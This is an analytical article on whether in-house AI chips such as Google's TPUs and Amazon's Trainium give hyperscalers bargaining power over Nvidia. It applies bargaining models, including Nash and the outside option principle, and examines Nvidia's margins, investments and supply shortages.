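Few customers of the smaller cloud companies seem to want to switch from Nvidia. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of Nebius, a GPU rental company, said that 99% of the demand it sees is for Nvidia GPUs. Anissa Gardizy of The Information reported this in *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say 'No' to TPUs Amid Google's Push*, about a week after Google announced that it would sell TPUs directly. Executives from Lambda and CoreWeave, two similar companies, also said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

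The 99% figure probably understates demand for other chips. Nebius doesn't offer TPUs, so customers who want them have good reason to go to Google instead. All three companies also depend heavily on Nvidia, which is their largest supplier, an important investor and in some cases a major customer.

The few customers who ask Nebius about TPUs are often former Google employees who have used them, which suggests that unfamiliarity is a large part of the barrier. Boroditsky expects a wider mix of chips eventually, if software under development makes it easier to use several kinds.

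Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, a cloud company would still do best to serve the 90%. If cloud companies follow that reasoning, TPUs can remain scarce outside Google's own cloud, which gives developers less reason to learn them. Google talked to CoreWeave and another cloud company, Crusoe, about hosting TPUs, but largely without success. For Anthropic's TPUs, it turned to Fluidstack, a newer company, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt.

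The largest AI developers can spread the cost of a port over hundreds of thousands of chips, and they need to tune only a few models, whose dimensions they choose themselves. They also depend less on public software than small teams, which use PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang without modifying them. Dylan Patel said in Sequoia's interview that OpenAI made its own version of PyTorch long ago and that Anthropic also relies little on open-source tools.

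Google and Amazon can move their own models off Nvidia, but they also buy GPUs to rent to cloud customers, who choose their own chips. That limits how many of its Nvidia purchases a hyperscaler could credibly threaten to cut.

### Kernels written by AI

AI may greatly reduce the work of writing kernels. Patel said that AI models are now great at writing them, and that this at least partly removes Nvidia's software advantage. In April 2026, AWS released tools that help coding assistants such as Claude Code write NKI kernels and measure their performance. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon's new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) reports that AI agents drove the testing of TorchNeuron. But neither Patel nor Amazon gives figures for how much engineering time AI saves on a port.

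Measurements are available for Axon, a kernel generator by Kothari and colleagues that uses mathematical search instead of a language model. In one common step, a language model multiplies all of a token's numbers by one factor before a matrix multiplication, so the chip's matrix unit would normally have to wait for the factor. In one of its results, Axon reorders this step so that the chip does the matrix multiplication first and applies the factor afterwards.

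For example, suppose the token's numbers are 2 and 4, the factor is 0.5 and the weights are 3 and 1. Applying the factor first gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Multiplying by the weights first gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10, and applying the factor then gives 5 again. In the new order, with the weights first, another part of the chip can calculate the factor while the matrix unit works.

Axon checks mathematically that such changes don't alter the result. Its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned ones, by up to 1.35 times. Kothari and colleagues say they would have to rethink parts of the design to support GPUs, so Axon can't yet move kernels between Nvidia and Amazon chips.

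Kernel writing suits automation because a computer can check a kernel against a slower version and then time it. Much of the work on Qwen3.5 involved other tasks, such as deciding how to divide the model among chips and how to store its data. One group of changes raised output by 9.2% with four requests running at once but lowered it by 5.3% with eight, so someone had to decide which kind of customer to prioritize. The port still took hundreds of hours in 2026, at a company with strong coding models of its own. AI has probably reduced the cost considerably, but it hadn't made the port routine.

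### Patel's view of the "CUDA moat"

Patel told Sequoia that Nvidia's software advantage, which investors often call the "CUDA moat", comes more from open models designed for GPUs than from CUDA itself. In his account, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Zhipu (maker of GLM) and other Chinese developers design their open models for GPUs, so companies that serve or adapt those models need Nvidia's chips to run them well, even if they have no interest in writing CUDA kernels. Patel said Google could create similar demand for its TPUs by releasing very good open models designed for them. Google already publishes a family of open models called Gemma.

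Better tools alone may therefore not persuade small companies to switch, since TorchTPU can't change a model's dimensions. But Ironwood beat the B200 on Kimi K3 and, in FP8, on GLM-5.2, which weakens the argument because Patel had named the developers of both models as examples. Tuned software can evidently make up for dimensions chosen with GPUs in mind, and Google is now paying for much of that tuning for the most popular open models.

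## How an alternative changes what Nvidia charges

A company that can move its models to another chip has something to bargain with, but economists' models of negotiation differ on how much an alternative lowers the price. To see why, suppose a GPU costs Nvidia $7,500 to make and is worth $50,000 to a hyperscaler, which buys it for $30,000. Nvidia gains $22,500 and the hyperscaler gains $20,000, for a total gain of $42,500. The hyperscaler then develops an equivalent in-house chip that would cost it $24,000, including moving its software. These figures are invented, but the fourfold mark-up matches the one implied by Nvidia's gross margin.

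### How two sides divide a gain

Any price between $7,500 and $50,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that product is (price − 7,500) × (50,000 − price), which peaks at $28,750, where each side gains $21,250. Nash measured each side's gain relative to what it would get if the talks failed, so the chosen price depends on those fallbacks.

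Nash's rule leaves out the haggling itself. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, survey models that include it. In the best known, which is Rubinstein's own, the two sides take turns making offers, and every refusal delays the deal. Suppose each round of delay costs both sides a tenth of what they would eventually get. Whoever makes the first offer must leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. If the first side keeps a share x, then:

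1 − x = 0.9x

This gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53%. If Nvidia makes the first offer, the price is about $29,900, almost the same as in the example. As the rounds get shorter, going first matters less and the outcome approaches Nash's.

Patience also affects the price. If the rounds of bargaining are very short and the hyperscaler is twice as impatient as Nvidia, it gets only a third of the gain and pays about $35,800. An AI company racing to release a model may well be the less patient side, and having its own chips could help by letting it wait longer for a deal.

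### Two ways to count the alternative

The hyperscaler could gain $26,000 by using its in-house chip instead of buying from Nvidia. Under the outside option principle, this alternative affects Nvidia's price only if it is better for the hyperscaler than the deal it would otherwise get. That deal would gain the hyperscaler only $20,000, so Nvidia has to cut its price to $24,000 to match the in-house chip, but no further.

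The other method subtracts the alternative before dividing the gain. A deal now makes the two sides only $16,500 better off, because the hyperscaler could have had $26,000 anyway. If Nvidia still gets 53% of the gain, it makes about $8,700 and the price falls to about $16,200. The two rules are:

outside option: price = the smaller of (old price) and (cost of the alternative)

divided gain: price = production cost + Nvidia's share × (cost of the alternative − production cost)

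| Cost of the in-house chip | Price under the outside option principle | Price when the remaining gain is divided |
|---|---|---|
| No in-house chip | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $24,700 |
| $35,000 | $30,000 | $22,100 |
| $24,000 | $24,000 | $16,200 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $11,500 |

The rules differ most when the alternative is poor. A $40,000 in-house chip gives the hyperscaler no leverage under the first rule, but saves it $5,300 per GPU under the second.

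The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about when the hyperscaler benefits from its alternative. Under the outside option principle, it gets nothing from the alternative until it leaves the negotiation. Suppose Nvidia offers $23,900 and the hyperscaler threatens to leave unless the price drops to $16,200. Leaving would cost the hyperscaler $100 more per chip than accepting the offer, so Nvidia has no reason to believe the threat.

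Dividing the remaining gain makes sense if the alternative pays off while the talks continue, or if the talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that impatience and the risk of a breakdown can each lead to Nash's solution, but that what counts as failure to agree is different in each case. In a wage dispute, for example, the income workers receive during a strike affects how the two sides divide the gain. A job elsewhere only sets a minimum on what a worker will accept, because the worker has to give up the dispute to take it.

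The outside option principle therefore better fits a threat that is costly to carry out. A company gets nothing from its own chips while it negotiates if it has yet to install them or move its software to them. Google is closer to the case where the buyer benefits from its alternative during the talks, because it already runs its models on TPUs and can keep adding more, so its TPUs might push the price below $24,000.

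Companies can also pay part of the cost of switching in advance. If $4,000 of the $24,000 is for moving software, a company that has already moved it can switch for another $20,000, so Nvidia has to offer $20,000. The first GPUs the company buys still cost it $24,000 in total, counting the software work, but if the software also works on later in-house chips, the company keeps its stronger bargaining position for later purchases.

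Experimental evidence is mixed. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the outside option principle predicted subjects' deals well compared with the conventional method of dividing the remaining gain. But game theory's predictions mostly failed in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993). Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this.

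The theory's predictions also depend on the rules of the negotiation. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a version in which a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer, without first hearing a counter-offer. This version has several possible outcomes, including some in which "this is my final offer" is a believable threat. In the example, $24,000 is best read as the most Nvidia could charge if it wants the sale, with lower prices possible.

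### Making some chips and buying the rest

A large buyer can more easily threaten to make its own supplies than a small one can. Katz (1987), in *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, modelled a single supplier whose customers differ in this ability. O'Brien (2002), in *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets*, describes those customers as a chain store and a small independent shop. The chain can pay a fixed cost and then obtain the product at a set price per unit, so the supplier has to leave the chain at least as much profit as it would make by doing that.

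For a hyperscaler, each alternative chip costs roughly what it takes to make plus a share of the fixed costs. Suppose each chip costs $20,000 to make and the fixed costs are $1 billion. The alternative then costs $24,000 per chip for a company that needs 250,000 chips, as in the example, and $21,000 for one that needs a million. For a company that needs only 100,000, it costs $30,000 per chip, which gives the company no leverage under the outside option principle.

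O'Brien adds that a large buyer may get a discount even if its threat to make the product itself isn't credible. The buyer may be able to hold out longer, for example, or hurt the supplier more by delaying. A discount from Nvidia to Google or Amazon therefore wouldn't prove that the TPU or Trainium caused it.

So far, the hyperscaler has either bought GPUs or used its own chips, but real hyperscalers do both. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, show that this can pay even when the company's own product costs more than the supplier's. In their model, the company builds some capacity first. The supplier then sets its price, knowing that the company will use its own capacity and buy only what it still needs. Having less left to sell, the supplier charges less:

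supplier's price = (highest price customers would pay + supplier's cost) / 2 − in-house capacity

The last term is in dollars because, in the model, the price customers will pay falls by one dollar with each unit sold. If customers would pay up to $50,000 for the first unit of computing and a GPU costs $7,500 to make, Nvidia would charge a company without its own chips $28,750. If the company can make chips for $24,000, it does best by supplying about 65% of its own needs, and Nvidia's price falls to $18,500. Even a $35,000 in-house chip would be worth making in small numbers because it would lower Nvidia's price to about $25,800, whereas under the outside option principle it would have no effect.

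A threat to build expensive chips isn't believable, but chips that a company has already built reduce what it needs from Nvidia. In Beladi and Mukherjee's formula for two rival companies that buy from the same supplier, each unit of one company's own capacity lowers the price it pays by a dollar and the price its rival pays by 50 cents. By this logic, Google's TPUs could also save Amazon money on GPUs.

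A supplier may even want its customers to have an alternative. Suppose an Nvidia GPU is worth $50,000 to a customer that must first spend $15,000 per GPU on software to use it. If the customer expects Nvidia to then charge $45,000, it would lose $10,000 per GPU, so it doesn't invest in the software. If a competitor will keep the later price at $30,000, the customer gains $5,000 per GPU and Nvidia makes a sale it would otherwise have lost. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can profit from inviting delayed competition for this reason when setup costs are large.

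An in-house chip might reassure its owner in the same way and make the company more willing to write software for Nvidia's GPUs. This effect is probably minor for hyperscalers because they have already used CUDA for years.

### When Nvidia can sell every GPU

All these calculations assume that Nvidia loses a sale when the hyperscaler leaves. If another customer will pay $30,000 for the same GPU, Nvidia loses nothing and has no reason to match $24,000. The hyperscaler won't pay more than $24,000, so it uses its own chip and saves $6,000, while Nvidia sells the GPU elsewhere at the old price. The in-house chip is still a good investment, but it hasn't changed what Nvidia charges.

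A severe chip shortage weakens the threat further, because the hyperscaler may want both chips. It gains $20,000 from a GPU priced at $30,000 and $26,000 from an in-house chip. If it has the money, electricity and space for both, it loses $20,000 by refusing the GPU. An in-house chip replaces a GPU only when something other than chip supply limits how many chips the company can install. For example, a company with space and power for only 100,000 chips has to give up a GPU for every in-house chip it adds.

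In 2025, Nvidia and AMD were building every GPU their supply chains allowed, according to Jonathan Ross (TBPN Digest, 2025). Ross led the team that built the first TPU and later founded the chip start-up Groq.

How much a second customer raises the price depends partly on how Nvidia negotiates. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues includes models in which a seller has one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the item is already made, and one buyer values it at $50,000 and the other at $30,000. If both buyers hear the seller's offers and can respond, the price is about $30,000. If the seller has to bargain with them one at a time, the price is about $25,000, the same as it would be without the second buyer. Nvidia's large contracts are private, so a shortage may not give it all the bargaining power it would have in an open auction.

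Nvidia will match the in-house chip only if the lowest price it would accept is below $24,000. That lowest price is what another customer would pay for the GPU, minus any extra value Nvidia gets from selling to this customer. If no one else wants the GPU, Nvidia starts from its production cost instead.

| Another customer would pay | Extra value of this customer | Lowest price Nvidia would accept | Result |
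|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Nvidia has GPUs to spare | $0 | $7,500 | Price falls to $24,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | Price falls to $24,000 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | Hyperscaler uses its own chip |
| $30,000 | $8,000 | $22,000 | Price falls to $24,000 |

An in-house chip therefore lowers Nvidia's price when Nvidia has spare supply, or when it values the customer for more than the immediate sale. Switching costs are one reason it might. Once a hyperscaler has paid to move its software to its own chip, that alternative is cheaper in every later negotiation, so Nvidia may accept a lower price now to discourage the move.

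Memory could be another reason for Nvidia to offer a discount. An Ironwood TPU has two-thirds as much HBM as a GB300, so if HBM is what limits Nvidia's output, three such in-house chips use up the memory for two GPUs. At a profit of $22,500 per GPU, each in-house chip could cost Nvidia $15,000 in lost profit, and a $6,000 discount that persuaded the hyperscaler not to build it would be worthwhile. But the discount works only if the hyperscaler would give up the memory and Nvidia could then get it. A company that wants every chip available would probably take the discount and build its own chips anyway.

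### Concessions other than a lower price

To keep the hyperscaler in the example, Nvidia has to make its offer worth $6,000 more per GPU, but it can do so without lowering the price. A lower price can be expensive if other customers hear of it and demand the same. A $6,000 discount on 100,000 GPUs costs $600 million. If customers buying another 900,000 also get it, the total cost is $6 billion. O'Brien makes the same point about laws that require a supplier to charge everyone the same price. These laws make each concession more costly to the supplier and so weaken its customers' bargaining position.

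Giving a customer priority in allocation may be Nvidia's cheapest concession during a shortage, because it still sells the same number of GPUs at the same price while another customer waits longer. Suppose a GPU earns its $50,000 evenly over four years, until newer chips make it obsolete. Delivering it three months early is then worth about $3,100 to the buyer, or half the concession required.

Nvidia can also invest in a customer that buys its GPUs. In 2025, it said it intended to do this with OpenAI. Suppose Nvidia sells a customer 100,000 GPUs for $3 billion and pays the customer $600 million for shares. If the shares are worth $600 million, Nvidia has made no concession, although the customer may still benefit from getting the money quickly. If they are worth $200 million, Nvidia has made a concession of $400 million, or $4,000 per GPU. Its gross margin on the GPUs stays at 75%, so investors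 who look only at the margin wouldn't see the concession. If Nvidia instead took the $600 million off the price, charging $24,000 per GPU, its margin would fall to about 69%.

Financing works in a similar way. If Nvidia lends a customer the $30,000 for four years at an interest rate four percentage points below a bank's, the customer saves $4,800 in interest. This is worth most to a young AI company that banks consider risky. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can already borrow cheaply, so they would probably prefer priority or a lower price.

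### Google's AMD servers

Before the AI boom, Google used a rival chip to get a better price from a dominant supplier, according to Groq founder Jonathan Ross in a September 2025 podcast interview, 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025). Google built 10,000 servers with AMD processors purely to negotiate better prices from Intel, knowing that Intel would win the business, according to a machine-made summary of the interview, 20VC's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025). A Chinese-language account, antonyreading's *#16 TPU 之父、Groq 創辦人 Jonathan Ross 的 AI 預言*, adds that engineers then removed the AMD chips and threw them away. It describes the discount from Intel as far larger than the cost of designing and testing the servers, but gives no figure for either.

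The outside option principle implies that the AMD servers would have had no effect if Intel had known that Google would never use them, but Intel couldn't be sure. Binmore and colleagues explain in their survey that when one side doesn't know how strong the other is, a weak bargainer may imitate a strong one. A strong bargainer may therefore have to do something too expensive for a weak one to copy. Ten thousand working servers are more convincing than a verbal threat, whether Google was bluffing or really would have switched if Intel had refused to cut its price.

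The tactic is much more expensive with AI chips. AMD had already designed its processors, and they ran the same kind of software as Intel's. A 5% discount would save a company spending $2 billion a year on processors $100 million, enough to cover 10,000 servers at $10,000 each. If an in-house AI chip programme cost $3.7 billion a year, a tenth of Nvidia's operating expenses, its owner would have to spend $74 billion a year with Nvidia to recover that through a 5% discount, or $18.5 billion with the 20% discount in the GPU example. Most companies would therefore need to use the chips as well as bargain with them.

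Ross also argued that AI companies will build chips mainly to control their supply, and only secondarily to cut costs. According to the machine-made summary, Ross said Nvidia could produce 50 million GPU processors a year but that a shortage of HBM limited it to 5.5 million finished GPUs. According to antonyreading, Nvidia may suddenly "find" GPUs for a company that starts its own chip project and approaches the memory makers directly. If memory is the limit, those GPUs must come from another customer's allocation.

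Ross had a commercial interest in this argument, because Groq's chips don't use HBM and a shortage of it helped Groq sell them. Nvidia has since brought in Ross and most of Groq's team in a $20 billion deal to license the start-up's technology (Fortune, 2026).

Still, the GPU example supports Ross's claim about supply. An in-house chip saves the hyperscaler $6,000 if it replaces a GPU, but is worth $26,000 if no more GPUs are available.

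## What buyers have obtained so far

Nvidia's contracts with its largest customers are confidential, so most evidence on whether in-house chips have lowered its prices is indirect. The best-known claim is about OpenAI, which had no chip of its own in use at the time.

### OpenAI's 30%

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia computing before installing any TPUs, and they attributed the saving to the threat of competition from Google's chips. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* retold this as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by credibly threatening to switch.

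Patel and colleagues get their 30% figure by counting Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount on OpenAI's GPUs. In their view, Nvidia protects its position at the leading AI developers by investing in them instead of cutting prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and cause investors to panic.

A rough reconstruction gives a similar figure. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell systems and $40 billion from Vera Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The apparent discount is then:

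apparent discount = investment per gigawatt / Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt

This comes to 40% for Blackwell and 25% for Vera Rubin. A mix of the two averaging $33 billion per gigawatt would give 30%.

This method is flawed because an investment is a concession only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares. If Nvidia paid $100 billion for shares worth $80 billion, the $20 billion overpayment would amount to a 6% discount on $330 billion of systems.

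The saving had also not yet happened when Patel and colleagues reported it, and most of the investment never came. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the letter of intent became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI's plans grew, and by August its existing and planned commitments totaled about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. The next table repeats the calculation with the smaller investment, still assuming the shares are worth nothing.

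| Investment and systems | Apparent discount on Blackwell | Apparent discount on Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion over 10 gigawatts | 40% | 25% |
| $30 billion over 10 gigawatts | 12% | 7.5% |
| $30 billion over 12 gigawatts | 10% | 6% |

The shares have value. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $23.7 billion in net gains on the company's equity holdings in the six months to July 2026. That total includes other holdings, so it doesn't show how the OpenAI stake performed. But if Nvidia profits from its investments in customers, it isn't obviously giving them a discount.

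### Why else Nvidia might invest

OpenAI's threat to buy TPUs is only one possible reason for the investment. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave another on the August call, saying that the leading AI developers want more computing than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support, so Nvidia helps them pay for it. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them and arranged for six large investment firms to raise over $500 billion more.

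Google's behaviour supports this explanation. According to Patel and colleagues, it invested heavily in Anthropic to get TPUs used outside Google, accepting a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights. It also guaranteed data-centre leases for Anthropic's TPUs. By the reasoning behind the 30% figure, Anthropic would also be getting a discount on TPUs. Both suppliers pay their customers to buy, probably in part because the customers are short of cash.

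Nvidia also supports companies that have no chips of their own, most of which could not credibly threaten to leave it. It promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a data centre, so that lenders will finance the rest, and takes a share of any revenue above that minimum. As of July 2026, it had committed $36 billion to such agreements.

The TPU wasn't OpenAI's only alternative. In October 2025, within weeks of the letter of intent, OpenAI announced a 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD and a 10-gigawatt plan with Broadcom for chips of its own design. Even if competition won OpenAI better terms, it is hard to say how much the TPU contributed.

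Nvidia's latest deal with OpenAI is better evidence that Nvidia worries about rivals. In August 2026, it agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Ohio, up to $105 billion. The site will host only Nvidia systems for 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia would have little need for that restriction if OpenAI had no other source of chips. The first part of the guarantee should take effect in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

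The guarantee is probably worth much less to OpenAI than $105 billion. If it lowered the cost of financing the full amount by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2.1 billion a year, or $10.5 billion over five years. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, so the saving would be 5–7% of what OpenAI spends on one generation. In return, OpenAI gives up most of its ability to put other chips there.

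*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also cut its planned guarantee, from $250 billion to under $120 billion. Both the investment and the guarantee therefore shrank during a year in which TPUs became easier for outsiders to buy and use. If the TPU threat were the main reason for Nvidia's support, we would expect that support to have grown.

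### Nvidia's margin since 2023

Nvidia's filings show no decline in its gross margin as in-house chips improved. The margin should have fallen if those chips were forcing Nvidia to cut its prices broadly.

| Quarter ended | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 64.6% |
| April 2024 | 78.4% |
| July 2024 | 75.7% |
| April 2025 | 61.0% |
| July 2025 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | 74.9% |
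| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |

The figures for July 2024 and April 2025 are adjusted to exclude some costs, which raises them slightly relative to the others. The margin fell in April 2025 because NVIDIA took a large charge that quarter on the H20, a GPU it had designed for China, not because of competition. Without the charge, the margin would have been 71.3%.

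Nvidia's margin fell by several points from its peak in early 2024, but then rose through most of 2025 and 2026. In those years, Google began selling TPUs to outside customers, Amazon introduced Trainium3, and Microsoft put Maia into large-scale use.

Nvidia blames memory prices for the fall in margin it expects in January. Kress said on the August call that these prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She expected the margin to recover slightly, to 72–73%, in the fiscal year ending in January 2028.

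The size of the discount that a steady margin could conceal depends partly on how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from hyperscalers. They accounted for $60.1 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue in the October quarter, or 52%, according to secwatch.observer. If Nvidia's margin would be 75% with everybody paying full price, its costs are $25 for every $100 of full-price sales.

| Discount | Revenue | Gross margin |
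|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | 75.0% |
| 30% for one buyer with 5% of sales | $98.50 | 74.6% |
| 10% for all hyperscalers | $94.80 | 73.6% |
| 30% for all hyperscalers | $84.40 | 70.4% |

A 30% discount for one medium-sized customer would barely show in Nvidia's margin. A 10% discount for every hyperscaler would lower the margin by less than a point and a half, which a change in product mix could easily hide. So the record makes a large, general price cut unlikely, but it can't rule out smaller or more selective ones.

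The margin also doesn't show what Nvidia would have charged without competition. Perhaps Nvidia could have kept the 78% it earned in early 2024. But it moved from single GPUs to whole racks in those years, and new systems usually cost more to make at first.

### Prices and share

In August 2026, companies that build servers for operators such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle told their customers that many systems with Nvidia chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The increases apply to Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems and vary with the amount of memory.

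Rising memory costs may not account for all of the price increase. For example, a system might sell for $100 and cost $25 to make. If its price rises to $115 and Nvidia's margin settles at 72–73%, it will cost $31 to $32 to make. The price will have risen by $15, but the cost by only $6 to $7. This estimate is crude because servers contain parts that Nvidia doesn't sell and Nvidia's products are changing. If it is roughly right, Nvidia's customers will pay more than the full increase in cost.

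Nvidia would probably absorb more of the increase in memory prices if it feared losing its customers. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy memory from the same three manufacturers, so their own chips are becoming more expensive too. When a hyperscaler's alternative costs more, Nvidia can charge more without losing the sale. Fortune expects the hyperscalers' progress towards independence from Nvidia to depend partly on how much memory they can get.

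Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled in two generations, from $18 billion with Hopper to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, partly because Nvidia now also sells the processors and network equipment around the GPUs. Vera Rubin produces far more tokens per gigawatt, so a hyperscaler short of electricity can pay Nvidia much more per site and still pay less per token.

Cloud rental prices are easier to observe than Nvidia's sale prices but hard to interpret. Cloud companies charged around $8 an hour for an H100 early in the AI boom and often $2 to $3 by 2025. But a GPU loses value as better ones arrive and its shortage eases, whether or not hyperscalers make their own chips. The rent also goes to the cloud company, which may have paid Nvidia the full price years earlier.

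Nvidia's market share depends on whether one measures sales or computing capacity. Press estimates of its share of AI chip sales run as high as about 90%, while Epoch AI estimates that it supplied just over 66% of the capacity shipped by the end of 2025. Both could be roughly right. If Nvidia charges four times as much per unit of capacity as other companies spend to obtain theirs, its 66% of capacity accounts for 89% of spending. If it charges twice as much, the share is 80%. Sales figures can therefore understate the importance of in-house chips, because one of the main attractions of these chips is that they cost their owners less.

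### How a shortage hides the lever

Nvidia's steady margin and rising prices are not strong evidence against the bargaining argument, because Nvidia has no GPUs to spare. A buyer's threat to leave has little force while another customer is waiting for the same GPUs (see the previous section).

In August, Nvidia's customers forecast enough demand to double its business in the next fiscal year, but Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70% because supply was limited. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Kress raised the forecast to 75% in November. She had by then become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned.

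These forecasts suggest roughly how much hyperscalers would have to cut their purchases before Nvidia lost sales. If customers want 200 units of computing and Nvidia can supply 175, the shortage is 25 units. Hyperscalers buy about 52% of the supply, or 91 units, so they would have to cancel 27% of their purchases before Nvidia had unsold GPUs. No single hyperscaler is likely to cancel that much, and if they acted together they would have to worry about competition regulators.

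The real threshold may be lower, because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Nvidia also has an interest in describing demand as strong, but it has backed its forecast with commitments to suppliers, which rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If demand weakens, Nvidia will still have to pay for much of this capacity, which would put its customers in a far stronger bargaining position.

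Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. The end of the shortage will be a better test of whether in-house chips give buyers bargaining power. If they do, Nvidia's margin should fall further than it would from spare capacity alone, and buyers who can switch should get the largest discounts.

### Do stronger chips bring better terms?

Comparing the buyers avoids part of this problem, since they all face the same shortage. If in-house chips help buyers negotiate with Nvidia, Google and Amazon should be getting better terms than Microsoft and Meta, whose chips do fewer jobs. All four should be getting better terms than Oracle, which has no AI chip of its own.

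| Buyer | What its own chips do | Recent dealings with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Train and run its main models, and serve nearly 100 outside customers | Among the first to receive Vera Rubin |
| Amazon | Train and run its own and customers' models | Taking 2 million more GPUs over two years |
| Microsoft | Run models, but don't train them | Among the first to receive Vera Rubin |
| Meta | Rank ads and posts, with general inference from 2027 | Agreed in February 2026 to take "millions" of chips |
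| Oracle | It has none | Among the first to receive Vera Rubin |

The terms visible to outsiders don't match the strength of each buyer's in-house chips. Server makers that supply Google, Microsoft and Oracle alike warned of price rises. All three were also among the first to get Vera Rubin, as were CoreWeave and Nebius, two smaller cloud companies without their own chips. Early delivery is one of the cheapest concessions Nvidia can make during a shortage, so if Nvidia rewarded buyers with strong alternatives, we might expect them to get chips before the others.

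Nvidia's accounts do show one concession. In the July quarter, Nvidia gave certain customers with good credit longer to pay for very large orders, which raised the average time customers take to pay from 45 days to 60. It didn't name them, but they may well include hyperscalers. At 5% interest, an extra 15 days is worth about 0.2% of the price. If only half of Nvidia's sales had the longer terms, those buyers got about 30 extra days, worth 0.4%. Either figure is tiny compared with the savings from using an in-house chip, and any company placing such a large order might have got the same terms.

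Amazon's new agreement with Nvidia covers more than the 2 million GPUs. Amazon is also taking Nvidia's Vera processors, offering Nvidia's open models to its cloud customers, and using Nvidia's software for its warehouse robots. The published terms are consistent with two explanations: Amazon may have received a lower GPU price in exchange, or Nvidia may have used the shortage to sell Amazon more products.

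The most visible financial help has gone to AI developers, which have weaker credit than hyperscalers and mostly depend on chips that other companies design. Nvidia expects the developers it supports financially to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. Hyperscalers have little use for such help, and outsiders can't see any price cuts they may get instead. Comparing the two groups therefore gives only weak evidence, but it doesn't show that stronger in-house chip programmes lead to better terms.

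Patel and colleagues say Google has more control over its hardware supply than other hyperscalers, which still have to stay on good terms with Nvidia. In late 2025, Google was limited mainly by electricity, and each TPU it installed took power that a GPU could have used. Its chips were therefore replacing GPU purchases, even if they did not affect the price of the GPUs it still bought.

Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with hyperscalers replacing some of its chips with their own. In the October quarter, its data-centre sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70% from a year earlier, going by the published totals, while those to other customers grew by 195%. In-house chips could explain part of this gap, since hyperscalers are the main buyers that have them.

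But other things affect the comparison. Hyperscalers rent GPUs from smaller cloud companies when they run short, and Nvidia counts those GPUs as sales to the smaller companies. AI start-ups and governments are new buyers, so their purchases are growing from a small base. From July to October 2026, sales to hyperscalers grew faster, by 23% compared with 18%, as Vera Rubin reached the market.

### Selling chips to other companies

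Outside customers now pay for hyperscalers' in-house chips, which is the best evidence that the chips are no longer just a way to bargain with Nvidia. A company wouldn't need outside customers for a chip it built only to bargain with its supplier.

Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs, which Patel and colleagues estimate is worth about $52 billion, is the largest known example. The rented portion of the order alone accounted for most of a $49 billion increase in Google Cloud's backlog in one quarter of 2025. Google expects its TPU revenue to grow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026).

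Amazon moved more slowly. In July 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first suggested that it might sell Trainium to data centres it doesn't operate (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). By the end of October, Amazon planned to do so in late 2027. Jassy said customers kept asking for it, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's earnings call. Trainium4, due around the same time, should have up to ten times the computing power of Trainium3 (金融界, 2026, *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速*).

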